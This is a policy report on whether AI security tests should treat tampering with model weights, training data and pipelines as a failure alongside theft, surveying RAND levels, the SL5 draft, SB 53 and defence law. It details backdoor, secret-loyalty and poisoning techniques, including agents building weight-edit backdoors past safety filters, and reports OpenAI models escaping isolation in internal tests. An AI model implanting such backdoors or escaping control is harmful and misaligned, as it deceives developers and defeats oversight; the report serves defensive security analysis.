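# Should security tests of AI developers count tampering with models as a failure?

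## What is tampering, and what does a test of weight protection measure?

Model weights are the learned numbers that, with the code that runs them, make up a trained AI model. Developers save the weights many times during and after training, and each saved copy is called a checkpoint. An intruder who gains access to a developer's stored checkpoints can copy one and so obtain the model. The intruder can also replace a checkpoint with an altered one. Nobody outside gains a model that way, but the developer goes on to test, sell and build on the altered one.

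Theft is copying weights and moving them out of the developer's control, while tampering is any unauthorised change to the weights, the training data or the training process. Tests of weight protection usually measure protection against theft. RAND, a US research organisation, estimated in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the most capable models fill terabytes, and expected their size to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. File size does not help defenders catch tampering in this way. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a "model swap" attack, in which an adversary trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate weights. This moves terabytes in, so a monitor on outgoing traffic would not detect them. An intruder who alters the weights on the developer's own machines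 needs to move almost no data.

### The training pipeline and who can write to it

An attacker can change a model without touching the finished file. The training pipeline consists of the data, filters, code, reward signals and machines that turn raw data into a model, and a change at any stage can end up in the weights. Most developers keep their pipelines private. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) documents in full the pipeline for a family of open models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS.

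The Apertus team collected openly available text, images and audio, and filtered out restrictively licensed material and pages whose owners had opted out of web crawling. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word fragment or its equivalent in an image or a sound. The first generation of Apertus trained on 15 trillion tokens, and version 1.5 added about 4 trillion for the smaller of its two models and 2 trillion for the larger. Post-training then shaped how the models behave through fine-tuning on example answers, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, and training on pairs of better and worse answers. The smaller model also had a last step guided by a published charter of values. The team released the weights on a public website, with a separate checkpoint for each main stage, including five for the smaller model.

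*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines training as a sequence of phases, each of which starts from the weights the previous one produced. An alteration to a checkpoint therefore carries over to every model built on it, unless later training removes the change. Banerjee and Aarne are unsure how often later training would remove poisoning introduced during pre-training.

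*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats the stages as security boundaries as well as steps in time. It objects to using the word "poisoning" without saying what was poisoned, which might be pre-training data, alignment data, an evaluation benchmark or a monitoring log. Write access also varies by stage. According to Banerjee and Aarne, outsiders can poison public pre-training data, but most post-training data is private, so poisoning it requires an insider. Outside data vendors are a partial exception, and so are users, whose "thumbs up" ratings may feed back into training. Banerjee's later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, adds that senior executives and technical leads have direct access to training infrastructure and can bypass the monitoring that applies to other staff.

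| Stage | What happens | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | The developer gathers web pages, code, purchased data and machine-generated text | Anyone who publishes on the open web; data vendors; AI models that generate training text |
| Filtering | Software discards unwanted or suspect material | Engineers and AI agents that maintain the filters |
| Pre-training | The model learns from the bulk of the data | Engineers, technical leads and AI agents with access to the training code or machines |
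| Post-training | Smaller datasets and reward signals shape behaviour | The same insiders; data vendors; users, through their ratings |
| Release | The developer packages a checkpoint and puts it into service | Staff who approve or carry out deployment; anyone with write access to the stored file |

AI agents appear in that table because they now do much of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects what the companies have disclosed. Anthropic's own model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the code merged at the company as of November 2026, and in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering there at any one time. Agents at the leading companies also generate and filter pre-training data and supply reward signals in post-training. People see little of this directly.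 Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50. Senior staff still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. But agents as well as employees can now write to the pipeline, and an attacker who gains control of an agent gains whatever write access it has.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security has long covered both theft and tampering. US federal law defines the field by three properties, and the *information security* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the wording. Confidentiality means "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure", so stealing weights breaches it. Integrity means "guarding against improper information modification or destruction", and includes authenticity. Tampering breaches integrity, which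 is why security writers call it an integrity attack. Availability means timely and reliable access to information, which an attacker can breach by flooding a data centre with traffic until it stops responding.

A single intrusion can breach more than one of these properties. Someone who wipes a developer's checkpoints, for example, damages both integrity and availability. The properties are still separate. Anyone can download the weights of an open model such as Apertus, so they aren't confidential, but a hospital that runs the model still needs to know that its copy is the one the Apertus team released.

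It is harder to say which modifications are improper when the person behind them is in charge. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized" modifications. Suppose a chief executive orders a change to a model and hides it from everyone else at the company. If the executive has the power to override the usual controls, it is awkward to call the change unauthorised, but the definition still covers it because it is secret. The sensible reading is that authority belongs to the developer's approval process, so a change hidden from that process is also unauthorised.

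### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne divide tampering by what the attacker wants. Model sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less able to act on its own, or more expensive to run. The term also covers planting bugs in a rival's training infrastructure to slow it down, which they consider quite plausible in an arms race but do not analyze. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker. Unlike sabotage, it requires the model to perform well, because a poor model will not be deployed where it could help the attacker.

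They grade subversion by sophistication. The lowest grade is systematic bias, such as a model that leans towards the Chinese Communist Party whenever politics comes up. They worry about it least because the bias appears in every relevant conversation, so an evaluator can find it by asking enough political questions, though people will disagree about what a neutral answer is.

A backdoor is harder to find because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A coding model might write sound software everywhere except in a US government codebase, where it introduces subtle vulnerabilities. A military drone might work normally until its camera picks up a certain visual marker, then fail to engage. The attacker can also require two triggers at once, such as an American codebase and the name of a specific company. The developer's own testers are then unlikely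 to hit on the combination by accident.

The highest grade is the secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to advance a particular actor's interests. According to Banerjee and Aarne, a model with a secret loyalty needs no trigger, schemes for the attacker in many kinds of situations, and adapts to avoid detection. They think it differs from a backdoored model mainly in capability, since the same poisoned data might produce a crude bias in a weak model and something like a double agent in a strong one. They judged that models at the time could not yet do this. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into models with public weights, and that audits of behaviour alone fail to detect them.

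Part of that disagreement is about what "secret loyalty" means. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* places loyalties on two scales. The first is how broad the conditions are under which the loyalty operates, from one narrow trigger to continuous judgement of the context. The second is how freely the model chooses its actions. On this definition, a model with a narrow trigger can be secretly loyal, provided somebody caused the loyalty intentionally and did not disclose it. Banerjee and Aarne reserve the term for models that judge the context continuously and choose their actions freely. It seems better to think of a continuum, with a simple backdoor at the low end of both scales and the scheming agent at the high end.

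### How an adversarial security test works

An adversarial test has people attack a developer's defences, rather than relying on the developer's written description of them. Whoever commissions the test first sets the assumed attacker's team size, money, time and starting access. A red team plays that attacker within those limits, and the defender (the developer's own staff and systems) tries to keep the red team out or catch it. NIST's *blue team* entry specifies that the defence should run over a significant period and in realistic working conditions.

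A white team referees between the attackers and the defenders. According to NIST's *White Team* entry, it enforces the rules, scores both sides and makes sure that the exercise does not disrupt the defender's real work. It also helps choose the metrics beforehand. The term can also refer to the small group that knows in advance about an unannounced attack. A tampering test would probably need one body to fill both roles, because a defender who knows that a change is coming will look for it.

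Banerjee and Aarne take as their precedent Eligible Receiver 97, a US military exercise held in 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency, using only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment, showed that the defences of military networks and critical infrastructure were inadequate. The result helped bring about what later became US Cyber Command. Finding weaknesses is valuable, but to determine whether a site passes or fails, a test also needs a failure condition, which is an event agreed beforehand that means the site has failed, and the referee must rule on whether that event took place.

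For theft, a failure condition is easy to state and check. The site could fail if the red team gets a complete copy of the weights, or of a harmless file of the same size, onto a machine outside the site. If the red team succeeds, it can give the referee the file as proof. If it doesn't, the site has passed against an attacker of that strength. This test measures whether the attacker can get weights out, but not whether the same attacker could have overwritten them after reaching the same storage.

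A red team also needs a wider range of skills to test for tampering. Banerjee and Aarne point out that people skilled at breaking into networks usually lack expertise in attacks on machine learning, and that specialists in those attacks may lack a spy agency's tradecraft. They propose splitting the work between intelligence-community teams, which would try to reach the training systems, and private security firms, which would start from various assumed levels of access and try to corrupt a model.

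### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

Banerjee and Aarne take their assumed attackers from a scale that RAND published in 2024. The scale sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, which a site reaches when it can probably stop attacks of that class. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report about protecting research know-how, reproduces the definitions.

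| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical attackers | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies; also insiders | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies | SL4 |
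| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

Each class includes the abilities of those below it. The claimed protection is less certain at the higher levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them. OC3 is an odd class because it includes both a group of ten outside professionals and a lone insider, who has far less money and skill but may be, for example, a senior member of the research team.

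RAND chose to concentrate on theft. When its experts rated how feasible each method of attack was, they counted an attack as successful only if it directly helped the attacker to steal weights, so an SL3 rating measures protection against theft. Many of the same defences would also hinder a tamperer, since both kinds of attacker have to get past passwords and access controls. But the ranking of attacks by difficulty may well be different for tampering. An insider who wants the weights has to get terabytes past the site's boundary, whereas an insider who wants to alter the training data may need only the access that comes with the job. A site could earn SL3 against theft and still be open to tampering by the weakest attacker in that class. RAND's method also allows a site to have more than one grade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, for example, give research know-how its own five levels and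 accept that a company might aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its know-how.

The harder problem is evidence. A red team can prove theft by producing the stolen file. It can also prove that it altered a checkpoint, but not whether the developer would have found out, because a developer who has missed the change behaves exactly like one who has nothing to report. A government that wants to test AI developers has to decide whether tampering should count as a failure alongside theft and, if so, how a referee can score it when no data leaves the site and no alarm sounds.

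## Do present standards, laws and company policies count tampering?

Most documents that define how AI developers should protect their models now list tampering as something to prevent, but this commits developers to little unless somebody checks whether the protection works. The most detailed one, a draft standard for the highest level of security, requires tests against theft but no equivalent test for altered weights or training data.

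### From theft to sabotage

RAND's 2024 report covers only the "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, where mimicry means building a lookalike model without taking the original file. RAND acknowledged that a model's integrity and availability also matter, but left both out. It gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. First, weights embody everything expensive about a model, including computing power, data and algorithmic improvements, so a thief who has them can run the model cheaply and without restrictions. Second, weights are easier to guard than the rest of the system, because many engineers need to know a model's architecture and much of the training data comes from public sources.

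These are good reasons for protecting secrets, but they don't carry over to tampering. There is little point in keeping training data from the open web confidential, but there is more reason to worry about its integrity because strangers can write to it. RAND also saw no value in securing particular copies of a model once the developer has published the weights. That is right about theft, but securing those copies can still protect them from tampering.

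RAND's list of attacks also focuses on stealing weights. The team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and looked for real cases of each method the experts suggested. The resulting list has 38 "attack vectors", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. They range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. A few involve a kind of tampering, such as planting a backdoor in a security product, but only as a way to reach the weights. The list does not include poisoning of the training data as a separate attack.

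In RAND's 2026 follow-up on research know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, but their concern was again unauthorised disclosure. Neither report covers someone who quietly corrupts a rival's research results without reading anything of value.

Nevo, the 2024 report's first author, has since taken a broader view. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's essay for the Institute for Progress, proposes a two-to-three-year national programme to protect strategically important AI from "theft, malicious modification, and sabotage". Part of Nevo's case for government involvement is that companies have too little incentive to pay to prevent tampering. If a foreign adversary plants backdoors to use in a future war, the company's profits do not suffer in peacetime.

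Nevo also proposes stricter access controls than RAND, which suggested "copy-resistant interfaces" that let staff use the weights without being able to read all of them. Nevo wants every interface to the weights, including those for insiders, hardened against "exfiltration or unilateral modification". This covers changing the weights as well as copying them, and it implies that no employee should be able to change a model alone.

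Nevo proposes quarterly "live-fire" exercises led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA. The attackers would use previously unknown software flaws, physical intrusion and insider credentials, and companies would have to fix critical weaknesses quickly. But Nevo does not specify what the attackers should try to accomplish, so a team that only tried to steal weights would satisfy the proposal. The essay also reprints RAND's attack vectors without adding any for modifying models.

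### What the SL5 draft requires

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, turned RAND's highest security level into specific requirements. They work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit effort to make it possible for leading developers to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. Version 0.1, from March 2026, repeats selected controls word for word from NIST's catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, and adds instructions for AI developers.

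The draft deliberately covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The full standard will build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department baseline, so existing baselines may later supply some of what version 0.1 lacks.

The draft clearly covers tampering. Its security objectives are confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the assets to protect include inputs that an attacker could use to "poison or backdoor" a model. Thiergart and colleagues expect hostile states to want to acquire a rival's automated AI research or to prevent the rival from having it. They also treat AI models that might sabotage research as a threat, although this version contains no measures specific to them.

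The rules for buildings are less settled. They draw on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on secure facilities, but which parts a developer applies depends on whether it is mainly guarding against theft of weights and cryptographic keys, or also against sabotage and certain other threats. This is hard to reconcile with the draft's introduction, which makes integrity an objective for every SL5 site. A developer could apparently accept that objective and still choose its walls and doors only to prevent theft. The developer's own security chief or site manager would also certify the facility, and the draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

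#### The test for theft

Control SC-7(10) requires the developer to prevent exfiltration and to conduct exfiltration tests. Thiergart and colleagues expand on the prevention requirement. The weights sit in isolated parts of the network called Weight Enclaves, and hardware limits how fast data can leave them, so copying the weights out would take unacceptably long for an attacker even if nobody noticed the attempt.

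The control lets the developer decide how often to run the tests, and it does not specify an attacker's resources or what counts as failure. It does, however, require the developer to try to get data out and observe the result.

#### The screening of outside data

For poisoned data, the draft relies on a sequence of checks, mostly under control AC-4 and its extensions:

1. All data from outside arrives in a staging area that is physically separate from the developer's internal systems.
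2. Software screens it for poisoned training examples and other hostile content. This applies to text, images, audio, video and code.
3. Data that passes can move inside, while anything the software flags goes into quarantine.
4. People review the quarantined data, either all of it or a sample large enough to check how well the detection works.

Control SI-3, on malicious code, treats poisoned training data as a form of malware, so the usual duties apply, such as regular scans, updated detectors and alerts to staff. Developers also record which version of a detector screened which data, so that they can rescan old data when a better detector becomes available. Rescanning could expose tampering long after it happened.

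These requirements are demanding, but they do not amount to a test. The reviewers in step 4 see only what the software has flagged, so they can learn how often it raises false alarms but not how often it misses a poisoned file. The screening also applies only to data arriving from outside, so an employee who edits a dataset that has already been admitted does not have to send it through the staging area again.

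Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the screening is weak. They write that the best available defences are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries" and call for more research. One unresolved question listed in an appendix is how to test or certify that a detection system is robust.

#### Signed code and verified hardware

The draft adapts three extensions of SI-7, a control on software integrity. SI-7(9) requires AI chips to verify their own start-up process, and SI-7(10) requires them to reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature. SI-7(15) extends the rule to all code that runs on the chips in a Weight Enclave. Other controls ban interactive programming inside the enclaves and require two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights. Encryption between chips and between sites must also detect changes to data in transit.

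Together these would make it hard for an intruder to run a script that edits the weights. But SI-7 in this draft calls for authenticating programs and firmware. It does not require the developer to check stored weights or training data against an approved original. A properly signed program can still train a model on poisoned data. Even the guidance on signed code is largely about theft, since it tells developers to prevent anyone from chaining approved operations together to leak confidential information.

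The draft does require some integrity tests of hardware. Under SR-5(2), a developer must examine a sample of AI chips before accepting them, and confirm that the chips keep the host computer out of protected memory and reject unsigned code. Under SR-10, it must inspect critical components for tampering before first use and periodically afterwards, with techniques such as X-ray imaging and electrical testing. These are the draft's closest equivalents, for tampering, to SC-7(10). No control in version 0.1 requires anyone to alter a checkpoint or dataset to test whether the developer notices.

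This probably reflects the state of the technology more than a judgement that tampering matters less. The limit on outgoing data works even if nobody spots the thief, whereas screening for poisoning works only if the detector recognises it. A developer can therefore reasonably promise to pass an exfiltration test, but nobody can yet promise to catch sophisticated poisoning. That justifies not setting a pass mark, but it doesn't justify not measuring.

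### Proposed levels for integrity

Banerjee and Aarne explain why integrity lags behind. Companies lose revenue and customers through outages, so they have a commercial incentive to protect availability. RAND's work dealt with at least part of confidentiality, but nobody had produced a comparable framework for integrity that mapped the threats and set out levels of defence.

As a remedy, they propose a voluntary standard from NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, that covers both confidentiality and integrity. They argue against a separate integrity standard because companies would then face several competing sets of requirements. The integrity protections would have three levels, matched to the attackers in RAND's SL3, SL4 and SL5. NIST would write the SL3 protections first, then SL4, and would finish SL5 once the necessary technology had matured.

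The proposed contents go further than the SL5 draft on weights and data. During development, the standard would address:

- records of where training data came from
- version control and fingerprinting for models
- approval by more than one person
- monitoring for insider threats

In deployment, the developer would regularly check that the weights in service match a signed fingerprint of the approved ones. It could also prove to users which model they were talking to, what standing instructions it had, and which published specification of behaviour had guided its training. Of these, proof of the specification would matter most against a chief executive who wanted a model with private loyalties, because the specification is a public statement of whom the model should serve.

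For each level, Banerjee and Aarne specify the attacker's budget and team, but the scheme's weakness is that they do not say what a developer must be able to detect or how it would show this. They recommend government red-team exercises separately and do not make the results a condition of any level. They also favour clear standards over mandatory audits. A developer could therefore plausibly claim SL3 integrity by installing the listed controls, even if nobody had tried to defeat them.

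Industry has made progress on one item in their list. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) describes a scheme for digitally signing models, developed by a working group led by staff of Wiz, Cohere and Microsoft. An organisation first signs its models, so that users can verify that nobody has changed them without permission. It then links the signatures, so that users can trace a model's ancestry through the supply chain, and finally adds formal attestations and rules about which models it will accept. Checking signatures would catch a crude replacement of the finished file. If someone poisoned the model during training, though, the developer would sign the poisoned model and the signature would be valid.

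### What the law counts

California has gone furthest in naming tampering in law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), passed in September 2025. The act covers "frontier models", which are trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

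Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The first kind is unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury". Modification therefore counts on the same terms as theft, but only when someone is killed or injured. A developer has no duty to report under this heading if a foreign agency plants a backdoor in a model but has not yet used it, or if the agency steals the weights and nobody has come to harm.

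Two other kinds of incident could cover some tampering without proof of injury from altered weights:

- The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, which can include more than $1 billion of damage from a cyberattack that a model conducts without meaningful human supervision.
- The second is a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A model with a secret loyalty might qualify, and here the act does not require that anyone has been hurt.

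The act's wording leaves some doubt about whether it covers poisoned training data. It refers to modification of weights, which it defines as numerical parameters adjusted through training. If an outsider poisons a dataset, the developer's own authorised training run changes the weights, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether the outsider modified them. The reporting deadline is a more practical limit, because it falls 15 days after the developer discovers the incident. A developer that never finds the tampering never has to report it, so one with poor detection will report fewer incidents than one with good detection.

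The act's other relevant provision applies whether or not harm occurs. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This applies to tampering as well as theft, including by insiders. Developers must follow their frameworks and must not make materially false statements about doing so. However, they can redact details to protect their security, and the act sets no minimum level of protection. They must also describe how they use third parties to assess their safeguards, but the act does not require an adversarial test of the weights.

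Federal law addresses the subject through military purchasing. Section 1512 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires a security policy for the Defense Department's own AI systems. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* lists data poisoning among the risks the policy must address, along with counterfeit parts, jailbreaks and unauthorised access. The department also had to review how effective its policies were and report on threats and security measures by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*.

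Section 1513 could matter more to the developers. It directs the Pentagon to create a framework of "cybersecurity and physical security standards and best practices" for certain AI technologies (quoted in Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters*, 2025). Ferraro, in *CMMC for AI*, calls this an important first and explains that the framework applies to AI that the Pentagon acquires, which brings in its contractors. The Pentagon must weigh the costs of the requirements against their benefits (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*). The framework could include a tampering test, because the Pentagon can make security a condition of sale without new legislation.

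The White House has its own framework for frontier models but had not published it by mid-October. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) describes it as a de facto licensing system and points out that even which models it covers is unclear. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a developer must guard against tampering to satisfy the administration.

### What companies have promised

Companies often express their security commitments in RAND's levels or in similar terms. RAND defined its levels by resistance to theft, so a promise to meet SL2, or even SL4, does not cover tampering. Nevo examined the second versions of Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's safety frameworks, both from 2025. For models that could substantially help someone to cause a mass-casualty event, DeepMind planned security at SL2, which Nevo judged too weak to stop criminal syndicates or insiders. OpenAI did not commit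 to concrete security measures or benchmarks, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. These documents are too old to show how well either company protects its models now.

The people in charge of security at these companies know about the problem. Thiergart and colleagues thank the deputy security chief of Anthropic, the security chief of OpenAI and a former security chief of Google DeepMind for contributing to the SL5 draft, but state that this does not imply endorsement of all of it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* has since called on governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. It draws on internal tests of hacking ability in which OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure. An attacker with that kind of access might be able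 to tamper with a model. However, the proposal only asks for regulation and does not bind OpenAI to any particular protection for its weights.

For now, SB 53 probably does more than these voluntary statements to make large developers address tampering publicly. Readers can at least check whether the passage on unauthorised modification in each framework contains anything specific.

| Document | Theft | Tampering | Required test |
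|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's 2024 report | The whole subject | Acknowledged but out of scope | Levels measure resistance to theft only |
| Nevo's proposed sprint | Named as a threat | Named as malicious modification and sabotage | Quarterly red-team exercises proposed, with no stated goal for the attackers |
| SL5 draft, version 0.1 | Limits on outgoing data; isolated networks | Integrity is an objective; screening of outside data; signed code | Exfiltration tests and hardware checks, but no test with altered weights or data |
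| Banerjee and Aarne's proposed standard | Included | Included at SL3, SL4 and SL5 | None tied to the levels |
| Coalition for Secure AI's signing framework | Not the purpose of signing | Signatures reveal later changes to a model | Voluntary guidance |
| California's SB 53 | Reportable if it causes death or injury; published framework must cover transfer of unreleased weights | Same terms for modification of weights | No adversarial test |
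| US defence act, sections 1512 and 1513 | Unauthorised access is a listed risk | Data poisoning is a listed risk | Depends on the Pentagon's policy and framework |

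## How can a model be altered from inside, and has it happened?

A test that included tampering would have to imitate the five main ways real attackers can alter a model. They can replace a finished checkpoint, edit some of the numbers in it, poison the pre-training data, poison the post-training data, or change the filters, reward signals and code that turn data into a model. These methods require very different access, and only replacement requires moving a file as large as the model.

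| Route | Access that would be enough | What the attacker could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a checkpoint | Write access to the storage from which the developer loads its models | Whatever the attacker can train into a substitute |
| Editing weights | Write access to a checkpoint, and the means to run the model while working out the edit | A backdoor that produces a short, fixed output; or general damage |
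| Poisoning pre-training data | A public web page or code repository that the developer will collect | A simple backdoor, with no certainty that it will take |
| Poisoning post-training data | Usually an insider's access, or a data vendor's | A backdoor that works across long, realistic tasks |
| Altering filters, reward signals or training code | Permission to change the code, as an engineer or an AI agent | Anything from slower training to a change in what the model learns to do |

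### Replacing a checkpoint

A developer's systems load a model from a stored file. An attacker who can overwrite that file, or change the setting that selects the file, decides which model everyone gets. The attacker can train the substitute elsewhere over months, so its hidden behaviour can be as elaborate as the attacker's skill allows.

The hard part of replacing a model is making a substitute that people will mistake for the original. If the weights are public, the attacker can download them and train them a little further. If they are private, the attacker must either steal a copy first or do the extra training on the developer's own machines. Preventing theft therefore makes replacement harder for outsiders, which is probably the best argument that a theft test is also evidence about tampering. It is much weaker evidence about tampering by an insider who already has the weights and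 some spare computing time.

A doctored checkpoint can also attack the computer that loads it. Some file formats can store program code alongside the weights, and that code runs when someone loads the file. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), such a file can give an attacker remote control of the computer before the model has processed anything, and this method is often more reliable than a learned backdoor.

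### Editing the weights directly

Banerjee and Aarne gave direct edits a low priority because they expected developers to spot them easily. They were thinking of crude changes, such as setting many weights to zero or adding random noise. Developers record a model's error rate each time they save a checkpoint, so they would notice a sudden jump between checkpoints. This reasoning holds for crude changes, but two papers from November 2026 describe precise edits that leave ordinary performance almost unchanged. Giving edits like these a low priority now looks like a mistake.

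*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a technique from Microsoft called Lazarus, which alters a model's neurons. These are small units that respond to certain patterns in the text and push the model towards certain next words. Many of them do almost nothing on normal inputs, so someone can rewrite a few of these without disturbing the model's usual behaviour. In Lazarus, the rewritten neurons stay inactive until a trigger appears, and then make the model write a short command of the attacker's choosing.

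A short command is enough because these models work as agents, with software that runs the commands they write. The command can download and run a much longer program from the attacker's server. The damage therefore depends on the agent's permissions and hardly at all on the size of the edit.

Zeng and colleagues changed seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in one layer of a model with 8 billion parameters. After they tuned the edit on 23 recorded agent sessions, the model produced the command in 98.8% of test sessions that contained the trigger and in none without it. With about 2,400 sessions for tuning, the rate rose to 99.7%. The edit worked less often on a 27-billion-parameter model, in 51% of triggered sessions with the small tuning set and 83.7% with the large one, so Zeng and colleagues overstate the result when they call that model "equally vulnerable". But an attacker may need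 only one success, and the edited 27-billion-parameter model scored close to the original on a mathematics competition and a set of command-line tasks.

The attacker in this work can modify a checkpoint before the developer deploys it, but has no control over the software around it. Within a company, this attacker would be an employee with write access. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports Microsoft's view that an outsider could do this equally well through a hijacked account, development pipeline or storage system.

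The need for expertise may not be much of an obstacle either. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, discovered the core of Lazarus autonomously in February 2026, using a model that Anthropic has since superseded. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents do the whole job. They gave two newer Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, the weights of small open models that interpret images, some sample pictures and a goal. The agents had to edit the weights and design a faint pattern that would act as the trigger when added to a picture. They were not allowed to train the model and had no internet access to look up earlier research.

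Three of the target models screen images for harmful content. After the edits, they passed 93% to 100% of the images they should have blocked as safe when those images carried the pattern, while their accuracy on normal images changed by at most two percentage points. Two other models read text in documents, and the trigger made them give the attacker's chosen answer in 78% to 100% of cases. Using the agents cost less than $30 per model, excluding hardware, and the runs on the screening models took from one to two and a half hours. Anthropic's safety filters blocked only one combination of agent and target.

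The edits changed between 0.0003% and 0.023% of each model's weights. The smallest edit altered 13,829 values out of 4.3 billion. On that model, the other agent changed 632,831 values and got an equally effective backdoor, so the percentages reflect how particular agents approached the task and don't establish how small an edit can be.

An edit also has to survive whatever the developer does to the checkpoint afterwards. Developers often compress a finished model by storing each weight less precisely. When Dabholkar and colleagues did this to their edited models, one screening model kept its backdoor in full, but in most of the other cases compression disabled the backdoor and ruined the model's normal answers. An attacker who does not know what the developer will do next could obviously break a model they meant to subvert.

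### Why a limit on outbound traffic does not help

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the site allows no more than 10 gigabytes a day to leave the network where the weights are kept, a thief would need 200 days to get the whole model out, which gives the defenders a long time to notice. The SL5 draft relies on this principle when it calls for hardware limits on outgoing data.

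Suppose an attacker wants to change 0.0003% of the weights, which is 3 million values, or about 6 megabytes. Specifying where each value goes might bring the total to 20 megabytes, a hundred-thousandth of the size of the model. All of this data travels inwards, so the outbound limit doesn't apply. Even if the site imposed the same limit in both directions, the edit would arrive in about three minutes. A limit tight enough to stop it would also stop routine software updates.

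The 0.0003% figure comes from a model with 4.3 billion parameters and may not carry over to one more than 200 times as large. The share might fall, because in Lazarus the number of neurons to edit depends on the length of the command, at roughly one neuron per token, rather than on the model's size. But Lazarus worked less well on the 27-billion-parameter model than on the 8-billion one, so a larger model might need a more extensive edit.

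The conclusion does not depend on the exact share of values changed. At 0.023%, the top of the range in *TrojanMaxxing*, the new values and their positions would total about 1.5 gigabytes, which would take just under four hours to arrive under the same two-way limit. But replacing the whole checkpoint would mean bringing in 2 terabytes, and an inbound limit would slow that as much as an outbound limit slows theft.

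Theft controls do constrain editing in one way, because an attacker who cannot take the weights away has to use the developer's machines to work out which values to change. The agents in *TrojanMaxxing* ran the screening models between 2,200 and 3,600 times to do this. Rules about which programs may run near the weights, and who may write to them, therefore protect against editing in a way that a traffic limit cannot.

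### Poisoning pre-training data

This route needs no access to the developer. The attacker publishes text where a developer is likely to collect it for training. People have disagreed about how much text this takes, because modern training corpora are so large that one might expect a few bad documents to have no effect.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted a backdoor that made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. Banerjee and Aarne infer that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That extrapolates far beyond 13 billion parameters, and gibberish is about the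 easiest behaviour to teach. But if the required number stays constant, training on more data offers no protection and makes the poisoned documents harder to find by sampling.

A more dangerous backdoor has to survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, examined whether one could. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text. Synthetic poison documents, which made up as much as 0.1% of this text, linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. They then used clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, through fine-tuning on examples, training on preferences and reinforcement learning.

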